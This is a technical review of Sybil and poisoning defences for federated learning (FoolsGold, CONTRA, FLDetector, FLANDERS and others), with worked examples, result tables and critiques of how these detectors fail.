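| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | One minus that | Rescaled | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1 |
| S1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| S2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

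The Sybils now have no weight, compared with 40% in a plain average. Pardoning reduces C's similarity to them from 0.60 to 0.60 × 0.60/0.98 = 0.37. Without pardoning, C would have kept only half its weight.

### Tests of FoolsGold

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on digit images, face images, network traffic and product reviews, with one honest client for each class. On the digits, they added up to nine Sybils to ten honest clients. FoolsGold kept blocking the attack, while the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum failed as the number of Sybils grew, even though the researchers gave Multi-Krum the exact number of Sybils. FoolsGold also withstood 990 Sybils against ten honest clients.

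Giving each honest client its own class favours FoolsGold because it makes honest updates about as different as they can be, so the researchers also varied how much the clients' data overlapped. With five Sybils, the attack success rate stayed below 1% on digits and faces at every level of overlap. Awan, Luo and Li repeated the digit test in *CONTRA* and measured a success rate of 6.7% when every honest client had a uniform sample of all the digits.

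### Adding a reputation score

Awan and colleagues' defence, CONTRA, keeps most of FoolsGold's steps but scores each client by the average of its $k$ highest similarities, so one accidental resemblance counts for less. With $k = 5$, an honest client with one similarity of 0.9 and four of 0.2 scores 0.34, but one of a pair of Sybils, with one similarity of 0.98 and four of 0.2, scores only 0.36. The server has to match $k$ to the number of attackers, which FoolsGold doesn't need to know.

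CONTRA also gives each client a reputation, starting at 1. In the image tests, the server subtracts 0.1 after a round in which the client's score exceeds a threshold and adds 0.1 after any other round. Clients with low reputations are less likely to be chosen for later rounds. The reputation depends on a client's history, but each change to it still comes from comparing that client with others.

The researchers simulated 100 clients, or 50 for a dataset of loans, and used 10% of them in each round. Between 5% and 50% of the clients were malicious and relabelled one class as another. The table shows results averaged over these shares and, for the image datasets, over different degrees of non-IID data.

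| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | FoolsGold: accuracy / attack success | CONTRA: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 77.4% / 2.7% | 82.2% / 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 73.9% / 2.9% | 78.0% / 0.8% |
| Loans | 85% | 77.8% / 4.0% | 82.3% / 1.0% |

FoolsGold and CONTRA both stopped most of the targeted errors, but FoolsGold's accuracy was 7 to 13 points below that of a model trained without an attack, and CONTRA's was 3 to 8 points below. Awan and colleagues say FoolsGold lost accuracy because it wrongly penalised honest clients. They don't report false positive rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost accuracy was due to the attack.

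### Looking for cliques

Anastasiadis and Refanidis (2025), in *Defending Federated Learning from Collaborative Poisoning Attacks*, look for groups of clients instead of scoring clients one at a time. In each round, the server computes the Euclidean distances between the final layers of the clients' updates and lists each client's $K$ nearest neighbours. When training ends, it counts how often each client appeared on another's list and links the pairs with high counts. It then searches for cliques, which are groups whose members are all linked to one another.

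A large clique is less likely than a pair to arise by chance, so the method uses a lower threshold for larger cliques. It multiplies the basic threshold by $1 - |C|/N$, where $|C|$ is the size of the clique and $N$ is the number of clients. With 30 clients, this lowers the threshold by 7% for a pair and by 20% for a clique of six.

The tests used 30 clients, three to seven of them malicious, for ten rounds. The method caught 96% of the attackers on medical records used to predict strokes and 94% on simulated bank transactions. The published precision and recall imply that the method also flagged about 4% of honest clients on the medical data and 15% on the bank data.

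The results depended heavily on $K$. With seven attackers in the bank data, the method made no mistakes when $K$ was 5 or 6. With $K = 4$ it caught only two attackers, probably because an attacker's list had no room for all of the other six. With $K = 8$, each attacker's list had at least two places left for honest clients, and the method caught all seven attackers but also flagged 12 of the 23 honest clients.

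### Honest clients with similar data

FoolsGold can handle honest clients that all resemble each other equally. If every pair has a similarity of 0.9, every client starts with a weight of 0.1, and the rescaling in step 6 raises them all to 1. But FoolsGold can wrongly exclude honest clients when a few are much more alike than the rest. Suppose two branches of a bank serve similar customers and have a similarity of 0.7, while no other similarity exceeds 0.2. Their rescaled weight is at most 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, just low enough for FoolsGold to exclude both. Pardoning doesn't help, because each is the other's closest match.

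Pairs of honest clients with very similar updates become more common as the number of clients grows. A hundred clients form 4,950 pairs, so even if only one honest pair in a thousand were that similar, there would be about five. Anastasiadis and Refanidis acknowledge that honest clients can form cliques by chance and suggest correcting for the number of comparisons.

CONTRA has the same difficulty. On MNIST data that was close to IID, with a third of the clients malicious, its accuracy fell from 83.2% to 76.9% when the server used 20 clients per round instead of 10. Awan and colleagues attribute the drop to CONTRA penalising a larger number of honest clients. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey, mentions experiments in which FoolsGold failed to train the model at all, possibly because it removed important updates.

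FoolsGold can also penalise an honest client whose updates resemble an attacker's, as it did in a network-traffic test with a single attacker. Pardoning protects the honest client only if the attacker's updates are even more similar to another client's, which may not be the case when there is only one attacker.

### Lone attackers and Sybils that vary

A lone attacker can easily escape a search for near-copies. When Awan and colleagues reduced the number of malicious clients from 20 to 1, CONTRA's attack success rate rose from 1.9% to 8.4%. Adding Multi-Krum, which looks for outliers, lowered it to 2.7%. Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with Multi-Krum against five Sybils and a separate lone attacker. The combination stopped both attacks, but neither defence stopped both on its own.

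Sybils can also avoid detection by making their updates differ from each other. MNIST images always have a black background, so many parameters have little effect on the model's output. When FoolsGold compared all the parameters, it missed Sybils that differed mainly in the unimportant ones. It caught them when it compared only the most important 10%. When it compared only the top 1%, honest clients began to look like Sybils too.

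In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) independently tested FoolsGold without its optional feature weighting. Ten simulated hospitals trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital, and Sybils joined from round 10. The table shows the model's AUC with ten Sybils, half of all participants. AUC is the probability that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

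| What the Sybils sent | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical random updates | 0.500 | below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| Random updates with similarity of about 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Random updates with similarity of about 0.92 | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| Random updates with similarity of about 0.50 | 0.792 | 0.897 | failed |
| Updates trained on reversed labels | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.892 |

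FoolsGold worked well as long as the Sybils' updates were more alike than the hospitals' updates. At a similarity of 0.50, the Sybils' updates were less alike, because the hospitals' updates shared medical patterns, and FoolsGold penalised the hospitals instead. With only five Sybils, a third of all participants, FoolsGold had given all the weight to the Sybils by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.464. A plain average would have given the hospitals two-thirds of the weight.

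Krum worked against the varied random updates because they were far apart in Euclidean distance. It failed when the Sybils trained on real records with reversed labels, because their updates were then close together.

### When direction and distance disagree

FoolsGold works best when honest updates have low cosine similarity, which they often do. In *Shielding Federated Learning*, Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022) gave clients equal amounts of IID data and measured how similar their updates were. After several rounds, even the highest cosine similarity between honest updates had fallen almost to 0, even though the Euclidean distances between them had shrunk over the same period.

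The researchers' explanation is that honest gradients approach zero as the model converges. Shorter updates alone wouldn't lower the cosine similarity, however, because it ignores length. A more likely reason is that the part all clients share shrinks faster than the random noise in each client's training. If the shared part has length $s$ and each client adds independent noise of length $e$, then in a model with many parameters

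$$\cos(g_i, g_j) \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}, \qquad \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert \approx \sqrt{2}\, e$$

Early in training, $s$ might be 3 and $e$ might be 1, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.90 and a distance of 1.41. If $s$ later falls to 0.1 and $e$ to 0.5, the cosine similarity drops to 0.04 while the distance halves to 0.71.

Other measurements partly agree. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, found that honest updates became nearly perpendicular within a few rounds on several tasks, including ones with handwriting split by writer and forum posts split by author. But Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, found that updates pointed in almost identical directions when clients had IID data and trained for several steps before reporting. When clients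 sent a single gradient instead, the similarities varied widely and many were negative, even with IID data. Taking several steps probably averages out some of the noise. But the clients in Wan and colleagues' experiments also trained for several steps, so this can't be the whole explanation. The stage of training may also matter.

A fixed similarity threshold is therefore unlikely to suit a whole training run. On MNIST, Wan and colleagues start with a threshold of 0.7 and lower it to 0.3 by about round 18. Their server links clients whose similarity exceeds the threshold and rejects the largest connected group as Sybils. It then divides the remaining clients into two clusters and rejects the smaller one if the clusters' directions differ enough. With 24 of 50 clients malicious, the model reached 95% to 97% accuracy under three attacks, compared with 98% for plain averaging with no attack.

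This server counts similarity against an update in its first check and in the update's favor in its second. The order works if the similarity between honest updates stays below the first check's threshold. If honest updates were as closely aligned as Li and colleagues found for IID data, the first check would reject the honest clients.

### What one tight cluster means

The five-client example shows the conflict between the two readings. If all the updates have length 1 and the server assumes one attacker, Krum picks S1 or S2, which each have a score of 0.84, while the best honest score is 1.60. FoolsGold gives the same two clients no weight. FoolsGold's result is correct here because S1 and S2 are attackers, and two attackers among five clients are more than Krum's guarantee allows. But if S1 and S2 were honest hospitals with similar patients, FoolsGold would discard good data.

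Knowing the maximum share of attackers is sometimes enough to decide whether to reject a cluster of similar updates. If at most 20 of 100 clients can be malicious, a tight cluster of 60 must include at least 40 honest clients, so rejecting it would be a serious mistake. If anyone can register any number of clients, the size of a cluster is weak evidence of whether it is honest.

A cluster of 15 clients could be entirely honest or entirely malicious under the same limit. Judging which requires knowing how much the data varies from one honest client to another. If similarities between honest clients' updates rarely exceed 0.3 at that stage of training, 15 clients with similarities of 0.98 are very suspicious. They would be less suspicious if they were clinics in the same city treating similar patients.

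Identity checks can limit the share of attackers. In Tertulino and colleagues' system, a trusted authority gives credentials to real hospitals, and the server ignores updates from anyone else. The server rejected all 15 Sybils that tried to join the ten hospitals, whatever their updates looked like, but it couldn't stop hospitals with valid credentials from poisoning their own updates. When the two largest hospitals reversed their labels, the mean AUC was 0.41 if the server averaged the updates and 0.893 if it took their median. The median worked better because the other eight hospitals were honest.

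## Predicting a client's next update from its past: FLDetector

In each round, FLDetector, which Zhang and colleagues released in July 2022, predicts every client's next update from its last one and from how far the model has moved since. It flags clients whose updates repeatedly fail to match the predictions. Methods that look for outliers or near-copies instead depend on how much honest clients differ from one another, which the server can seldom know.

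### The prediction

In a model with a single parameter $w$, a client whose loss is $w^2$ sends its gradient, $2w$, as its update. The client sends 2.0 when $w = 1.0$, and 1.6 if the server then moves $w$ to 0.8. The update changes by -0.4, which is 2 times the change in $w$, -0.2. This multiplier is the second derivative of the loss, also called its curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as $w$ changes.

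A model with many parameters has a whole matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. Each entry gives the rate at which the gradient for one parameter changes as another parameter moves. The Hessian usually varies from point to point, so an exact formula has to average it along the straight line from the old model to the new one. The mean value theorem, in its integral form, then gives

$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}), \qquad H_i^t = \int_0^1 \nabla^2 f\big(D_i,\; w_{t-1} + z(w_t - w_{t-1})\big)\,dz$$

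This equation is exact if the client's data stays the same, the client sends its full gradient, and the gradient is continuously differentiable. Real training meets these conditions only approximately. Many neural networks use ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero, where the gradient can jump. A client that takes several training steps before reporting sends an accumulated change rather than the gradient at $w_t$.

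The server has every term on the right-hand side except $H_i^t$. It can't compute this matrix, which depends on the client's private data. Storing the matrix would also be impractical, because the Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries.

### One curvature estimate for all clients

FLDetector estimates the curvature with L-BFGS, a standard optimization method that infers it from past steps. With one parameter, a single step is enough. The gradient fell by 0.4 while the model moved by 0.2, so the curvature is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. In a larger model, each step gives the curvature only in the direction the model moved, so L-BFGS combines several steps. FLDetector uses the last $N = 10$ changes in the global model and the matching changes in the aggregated update. As Cao and colleagues explain, modern versions of L-BFGS directly compute the product of the curvature matrix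 and a vector, without writing out the matrix. Here the vector is $w_t - w_{t-1}$.

The server's prediction for client $i$ is

$$\hat{g}_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat{H}^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The server uses the same estimate $\hat{H}^t$ for every client. It predicts each client's update by adding a shared correction to that client's last update, so it runs L-BFGS once per round instead of once per client. The correction therefore reflects the whole group. If the server averages the updates and all clients have equal amounts of data, $\hat{H}^t$ approximates the average of the clients' Hessians, and any malicious clients contribute to that average.

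### Why honest clients miss the prediction

An honest client can miss its prediction for two reasons. Its curvature may differ from the shared estimate, and it computes each update on a random batch of its data, which adds noise. If $\varepsilon_i^t$ is the noise in round $t$, subtracting the prediction from the honest update leaves

$$g_i^t - \hat{g}_i^t = (H_i^t - \hat{H}^t)(w_t - w_{t-1}) + (\varepsilon_i^t - \varepsilon_i^{t-1})$$

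To isolate the effect of the curvature mismatch, suppose again that the one-parameter model moves from 1.0 to 0.8, the shared estimate is 2, and there is no noise.

| Client | Sends at 1.0 | Prediction for 0.8 | Sends at 0.8 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, gradient $2w$ | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Honest, gradient $3w$ | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Malicious, sends the negative of $2w$ | -2.0 | -2.4 | -1.6 | 0.8 |

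The malicious client has the largest error, as intended. But the update from the honest client with gradient $3w$ also differs from its prediction, even though the client's data hasn't changed. An honest client with gradient $7w$ would have an error of 1.0 and look more suspicious than the attacker.

Such differences in curvature can have ordinary causes. If a model predicts $wx$ from one measurement $x$ and is trained with squared error, the curvature of its loss is twice the average of $x^2$. A hospital whose readings are twice as high as another's therefore has four times the curvature. The curvature doesn't depend on the labels, so in this model a client that trains faithfully on wrong labels is just as predictable as an honest one.

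Noise can easily be larger than the curvature error. If each update has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise in the difference between two rounds has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{2} \approx 0.42$, about twice the error of the client with gradient $3w$. Smaller batches increase the noise, so a client that computes its updates on 8 examples has twice as much as one that uses 32 similar examples. More varied data also increases it.

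As the model converges, it moves less in each round, and the curvature errors shrink in proportion. The error of the malicious client in the table also shrinks, because it comes entirely from the model's movement. If the model moved by 0.02 instead of 0.2, that client's error would be 0.08, while the noise would be as large as before. Late in training, FLDetector may therefore rank clients mainly by how noisy their updates are.

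### From errors to flags

The server turns the prediction errors into flags in five steps:

1. It measures the Euclidean distance between each client's prediction and its actual update, $d_i^t = \lVert \hat{g}_i^t - g_i^t \rVert$.
2. It divides each distance by the sum of all the clients' distances in that round, which gives $\hat{d}_i^t = d_i^t / \sum_j d_j^t$.
3. It averages the result over the last ten rounds to get the client's suspicious score, $s_i^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=0}^{N-1} \hat{d}_i^{\,t-r}$.
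4. It uses a statistical test to decide whether the scores form one group or more than one. If there is only one group, it flags nobody and training continues.
5. Otherwise it splits the clients into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and flags the group with the higher average score.

Dividing by the sum keeps early rounds, when errors are large, from dominating the average. It also makes each client's score relative to the other clients' errors, so the average score across 100 clients is always 0.01, however accurate the predictions are.

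Averaging over ten rounds reduces the effect of one unlucky batch but doesn't cancel the noise, because distances are never negative. The average score of a client with persistently noisy updates therefore settles at a high value.

The test in step 4 is the gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001) proposed in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set* for choosing how many groups to divide data into. Adding a group always makes the groups tighter, even in data with no real structure, so the gap statistic compares the improvement with the improvement expected in reference data that has no clusters.

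Suppose six clients have scores of 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.37 and 0.39. The sum of squared distances from the overall mean is 0.137. If the server separates the two high scores and measures each group from its own mean, the sum falls to 0.0004, less than 1/300 of the original. Splitting a large set of evenly spread scores in half would reduce the sum only to about a quarter. The six scores clearly form more than one group, so the server flags the two clients with high scores.

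Because of this test, FLDetector can vary how many clients it removes, whereas Multi-Krum removes a fixed number, and the server doesn't need to know how many attackers there are. But finding several groups doesn't show that one of them is malicious, and the split in step 5 always produces two. Suppose 60 typical honest clients each score 0.004, 20 honest clients with unusual data each score 0.014, and 20 attackers each score 0.024. The tightest split into two groups puts the unusual honest clients with the attackers, so the server removes 40 clients, half of them honest.

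The server can also make the opposite mistake and miss an attacker. If eight honest clients have errors of 0.2, one attacker has an error of 0.8 and another has an error of 100, the extreme attacker accounts for almost 98% of the total. The honest clients then score about 0.002 and the moderate attacker about 0.008. K-means puts the extreme attacker in one group and everyone else in the other, so the moderate attacker stays in the system unless the server repeats the test after removing the extreme one.

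Restarting training without the flagged clients wastes the work that honest clients have already done, and later detection wastes more of it. Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover to reduce this waste. The server estimates most of the remaining clients' new updates from the stored history. It requests real updates only in the first and last few rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate is abnormally large. In a backdoor test on MNIST with 40 malicious clients, retraining from scratch and FedRecover both cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1%, with a test error of 7%. FedRecover saved the clients an average of 88% of the work of retraining.

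### How other clients affect the test

FLDetector compares each client's update with a prediction based on that client's last update, but the shared curvature estimate, the normalisation and the clustering all depend on other clients. The curvature estimate can make the method work somewhat like a majority vote.

Suppose a share $p$ of the clients has curvature $a$, the rest have curvature $b$, and the server averages their updates. In the one-parameter model without noise, the shared estimate is then $\hat{H} = pa + (1-p)b$, and the two groups' errors are

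$$(1-p)\,|a-b|\,|w_t - w_{t-1}| \quad \text{and} \quad p\,|a-b|\,|w_t - w_{t-1}|$$

The smaller group always has the larger error, and the formula is the same whether that group is made up of honest clients with different data or attackers. A client that sends $-2w$ behaves exactly like one with a curvature of $-2$.

The table applies this to two populations of 100 clients, with the model again moving by 0.2. It also shows the results when the server combines the updates with the median instead of the average.

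| Clients | Aggregation rule | Shared estimate | Error of larger group | Error of smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 honest with $2w$, 40 honest with $3w$ | Average | 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 60 honest with $2w$, 40 honest with $3w$ | Median | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 72 honest with $2w$, 28 malicious with $-2w$ | Average | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 72 honest with $2w$, 28 malicious with $-2w$ | Median | 2 | 0 | 0.80 |

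In the first population nobody is malicious, yet the scores form two distinct groups and the server removes 40 honest clients. In the second, the attackers distort the average so much that the honest clients' updates also differ from their predicted values. The attackers' prediction errors are still about 2.6 times as large, but this ratio falls as the share of attackers grows. It would be only 1.2 at 45% malicious, and the difference would disappear near 50%. The median protects the curvature estimate from the attackers, but it also makes the honest minority in the first population stand out more.

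In practice, noise would blur these groups, and a large neural network doesn't have a single curvature, but the underlying problem remains. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, who propose a rival detector in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023), point out that a single Hessian has to be close to those of all the honest clients. They consider this inadequate when data is highly non-IID, since malicious updates can then resemble honest ones.

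*FedRecover*, by the same four researchers as FLDetector, reports the same weakness on a different task. They first used a shared Hessian to estimate the remaining clients' updates, but found it ineffective, with some recovered models doing little better than random guessing, so they estimated a separate Hessian for each client instead.

A shared Hessian may still be useful for detection despite that result. FedRecover uses its estimates to train the new model, so errors can build up from round to round. FLDetector receives a real update from every client in each round and starts its next prediction from that update. It also only has to rank the clients, so it can tolerate large errors as long as the attackers' errors are larger.

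Giving each client its own curvature estimate in FLDetector would create another difficulty, because the malicious client in the earlier table would then have zero prediction error. It sent -2.0 and then -1.6, which corresponds to a curvature of -2. With that curvature, the prediction for 0.8 would be $-2.0 + (-2)(-0.2) = -1.6$, exactly what the client sent. The server could reject negative curvature, but the loss of a neural network can have negative curvature in some directions even for honest clients. In this example, FLDetector catches the attacker because the attacker's updates, though entirely consistent with one another, change differently from everyone else's.

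### The theorem and its conditions

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a malicious client has a higher expected suspicious score than an honest one. The conditions are restrictive:

- The clients' datasets are IID.
- The server combines the updates by federated averaging.
- Each honest client's loss is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the model moves.
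- The learning rate satisfies $\alpha < \frac{1}{(N+2)L}$.
- The attack is untargeted, and each malicious client sends the negative of its true update in every round.

The theorem assumes IID data, which removes most of the problem with using one Hessian for all clients, because clients with similar data have similar curvature. It therefore doesn't cover non-IID data, where honest clients are most at risk of being wrongly flagged. It also doesn't cover backdoor attacks.

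With $N = 10$, the learning rate has to be below $1/(12L)$. The one-parameter example doesn't meet this condition even if every client's gradient is $2w$. The curvature is then 2, so $L = 2$ and the limit is about 0.042. The example's learning rate is 0.1, because an update of 2.0 moves the model from 1.0 to 0.8.

The factor $N + 2$ comes from a bound on an honest client's prediction error. Smoothness limits the change in the client's gradient to $L\lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert$. For a convex loss, which has no negative curvature, an L-BFGS estimate built from $N$ honest steps can add at most $(N+1)L\lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert$ to the error, for a total of $(N+2)L\lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert$. The model moved by $\alpha$ times the last aggregated update, so the condition on $\alpha$ keeps the honest error, ignoring noise, smaller than that update.

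The proof also has to show that a malicious client's error is larger, but the malicious client it analyzes is not the kind in the theorem. Its expression for the malicious error fits a client that was honest in the previous round and reversed its update in the current one. In the one-parameter example, such a client sends 2.0 and then -1.6. The prediction was 1.6, so the error is 3.2. The theorem is about clients that reverse *every* update, and their error in the example is only 0.8. The upper limit on an honest client's error also applies to these clients, so it can't distinguish them from honest ones.

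The published proof doesn't establish the conclusion for the attack the theorem describes, though the conclusion may still hold in many cases. In the noise-free example with averaging, it holds as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

Even a correct result about expected scores would not show how many clients the server misclassifies. Suppose the learning rate in the example is 0.04, which is within the limit, so the model moves by 0.08. If each update has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the curvature estimate is accurate, an honest client's error averages 0.34 and the malicious client's averages 0.43. The malicious client has the higher expected error, consistent with the theorem, but an honest client could easily have the larger error in any one round. A lower learning rate would make the theorem's condition easier to satisfy, but it would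 also make the attacker harder to distinguish from the noise.

### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector in 2022 on three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer. By default, 28% of the clients were malicious. Every client took part in every round, so the server always had each client's previous update. The server began looking for malicious clients in round 50.

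The attacks included an untargeted one and several kinds of backdoor. In one backdoor attack, the malicious clients multiplied their updates by 100, which is easy to detect. In the one-parameter example, a client that multiplied its true gradient by 100 would send 200 and then 160, while the predicted second update would be 199.6. Its error of 39.6 would be about 200 times that of the honest client with gradient $3w$, and a simple check of update length would also have caught it. Another attack, the distributed backdoor attack, splits a trigger into parts and has different malicious clients plant different parts.

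FLDetector missed no attackers on FEMNIST, and its false positive rate ranged from 0 to 20%, depending on the attack and the aggregation rule. This is encouraging because the data differs naturally from client to client, as each person's handwriting is different. But at the 20% rate, with 84 attackers among 300 clients, the server would have removed about 43 honest clients along with the attackers, and 66% of its flags would have been correct. If only 2% of the clients were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 9% of the flags would be correct.

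Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The text gives 84 attackers for FEMNIST, but a caption gives 28. For the distributed backdoor attack on MNIST with Krum as the aggregation rule, the results list a detection accuracy of 97% and a false negative rate of 100%. One of these two numbers must be wrong, because with 28% of clients malicious, a detector that missed every attacker could classify at most 72% of clients correctly.

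To see whether the curvature correction was useful, the researchers tested a version without it, which simply predicted that each client would repeat its last update. The full method detected attackers more accurately overall. The one-parameter example suggests a reason:

| Client | Error with the correction | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, gradient $2w$ | 0 | 0.4 |
| Honest, gradient $3w$ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
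| Malicious, sends the negative of $2w$ | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the correction, the malicious client looks the same as the honest client with gradient $2w$ and less suspicious than the one with gradient $3w$, because the size of the change is the same for a client and its mirror image. The server can distinguish them only if it also predicts the direction of the change.

Zhang and colleagues also compared FLDetector with a detector by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in which the server trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on honest updates should reconstruct them better than poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues let the server simulate honest updates for this training from the clients' combined training data, which a real server wouldn't have. Even with this advantage, the autoencoder detector was less accurate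 overall than FLDetector.

FLDetector's accuracy declined as the share of attackers grew and as the clients' data became more non-IID. Both declines are to be expected with a shared curvature estimate, because more attackers distort the estimate and more varied data puts more honest clients far from it. Varied data also makes the clustering step harder, because the honest clients' scores spread out and no longer form one compact group.

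Other tests used attackers who poisoned their updates in only some of the rounds. FLDetector is well suited to this case, because a client that switches between honest and poisoned updates is harder to predict from its past. In the one-parameter example, a client that is honest at 1.0 and sends the reversed update at 0.8 has an error of 3.2, four times that of a client that always reverses. If it sends an honest update in the next round, the error is large again, because the server now bases its prediction on the poisoned update. One poisoned round in ten therefore produces two large errors, and the average over ten rounds is 0.64 before normalisation. Attacking less often does less damage to the model but does not make the client look much more like an honest one.

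The adaptive test by Zhang and colleagues was harder because the attackers knew how FLDetector worked. They tried to harm the model while keeping their updates close to what the server would predict. These aims partly conflict, because keeping an update predictable leaves the attacker less freedom. Zhang and colleagues reported that FLDetector remained effective, but they tested only one way of balancing the two aims, so the result does not establish a limit on what any informed attacker could achieve.

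After removing the flagged clients, the server used robust aggregation rules to train accurate models with the rest. The malicious clients stayed the same throughout these experiments, which left enough rounds for the ten-round average to identify them. When Gabrielli and colleagues instead drew a new set of malicious clients in each round, 20% of the total, FLDetector's precision and recall fell to about 20%, no better than flagging a fifth of the clients at random. In later tests by Dou and colleagues, detection accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%.

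## Other ways to model a client's history

FLDetector predicts each client's update with a curvature estimate that all clients share. Other detectors instead record each client's last few models, a running sum of its updates, or only the training loss it reports. They also rely on a client's own record to different degrees, and some use it mainly to compare clients with each other.

### Forecasting all the clients at once

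Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks via Multidimensional Time Series*, treat the clients' models as a set of linked series to forecast together. Their detector, FLANDERS, uses the whole models that clients send back, not just the changes. In each round the server places these models side by side in a matrix $\Theta_t$, with a column for each client and a row for each parameter. It assumes that each matrix follows from the one before:

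$$\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}B + E_t$$

Here $A$ describes links between parameters, $B$ describes links between clients, and $E_t$ is random noise. The server estimates $A$ and $B$ from recent rounds by alternately fixing one matrix and solving for the other. A client's anomaly score is the Euclidean distance between the model forecast for that client and the model it sent. The server keeps the $k$ clients with the lowest scores and combines their models with any aggregation rule.

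Because of $B$, a client's forecast depends on other clients' past models as well as its own. If $\theta_j^{t-1}$ is the model that client $j$ sent in the last round, the forecast for client $c$ is

$$\hat\theta_c^{\,t} = \sum_j B_{jc}\,A\,\theta_j^{t-1}$$

Suppose the model has one parameter, $A$ is 0.9, and two clients last sent 1.0 and 2.0. If the forecast for client 1 gives a weight of 0.8 to its own past and 0.2 to client 2's, the forecast is 0.9 × (0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 2.0) = 1.08. If client 2 had sent 10 instead, the forecast for client 1 would be 2.52, and client 1 would look anomalous even though its own behavior hadn't changed. The fit sets these weights, and the method doesn't guarantee a minimum weight for a client's own past.

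FLANDERS limits this contamination by replacing a flagged client's model in the record with either an earlier model from the same client or the current global model. Gabrielli and colleagues also justify the replacement on the grounds that two successive poisoned models from one client would probably lie close together. If the first stayed in the record, the second would be quite predictable from it, and the client's score would fall to a normal level. FLANDERS catches a persistent attacker by comparing its new model with the replacement instead.

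A matrix that links every parameter to every other would be too large for a real network, so the server samples 500 parameters at random. $A$ then has 250,000 entries and, with 100 clients, $B$ has 10,000. The researchers fitted both to a window of two rounds, which supplies at most 100,000 numbers to match. Many pairs of matrices fit those numbers equally well, so the forecast depends partly on which pair the fitting procedure finds. Even so, detection with 80% malicious clients stayed perfect when the researchers sampled only 100 parameters, which suggests that catching these attacks didn't require a precise forecast.

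### Are honest clients more predictable?

FLDetector and FLANDERS both assume that honest clients are easier to predict than malicious ones. Gabrielli and colleagues tested this directly with one honest and one malicious client, which they followed for 50 rounds on MNIST. They used time-delayed mutual information, a measure of how much a parameter's value in one round tells about its value in a later one. For a parameter with value $x$ in one round and $y$ in the next, it is

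$$I(x;y) = \iint p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\,dx\,dy$$

where $p$ is a probability density. The result is zero if the two values are independent. The researchers averaged it over all parameters for each pair of consecutive rounds, then used a one-tailed t-test to ask whether the honest client's mean was higher. They kept the malicious client's models out of the global model throughout, as a perfect filter would.

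The comparison was repeated for four untargeted attacks. The Gaussian attack adds random noise to the model, while LIE, OPT and AGR-MM make calculated changes that can be much harder to distinguish from those made by honest training.

| Attack | p-value |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.7 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| OPT | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| AGR-MM | 4.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| LIE | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

All four p-values are far below 0.01, so this honest client was more predictable on average than this malicious one. But the sample consists of rounds from only these two clients. Following them for 500 rounds would make the p-values even smaller without showing whether another honest client, whose data might be scarcer or noisier, is as predictable. The t-test also requires independent observations, and consecutive pairs of rounds share a round, so the published p-values are probably too small.

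A difference in averages may also be too small to detect an attacker. If the test compared 49 pairs of rounds for each client, and both clients' values were roughly normal with similar spreads, the LIE result corresponds to a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. A random pair of rounds from the honest client would then look more predictable than one from the attacker only about 71% of the time. For Gaussian noise, the gap would be more than four standard deviations, and the two clients' values would hardly overlap.

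An honest client's predictability may come partly from the global model rather than from its own training. Every client starts each round from the global model, which changes little between rounds late in training, so an honest client's successive models will resemble each other whatever data it holds. The evidence for the assumption would be stronger if it came from many honest clients, including unusual ones, and from more than one dataset.

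*How to Defend Against Large-scale Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) measured how predictable client updates were across 100 clients and three image datasets. Its detector, VERT, trains a neural network to forecast a client's update from that client's last update and the last global update, then computes the cosine similarity between the forecast and the real update. Under a Gaussian noise attack on IID data, the average similarity was always close to 1 for honest clients and 0.86 to 0.88 for malicious ones.

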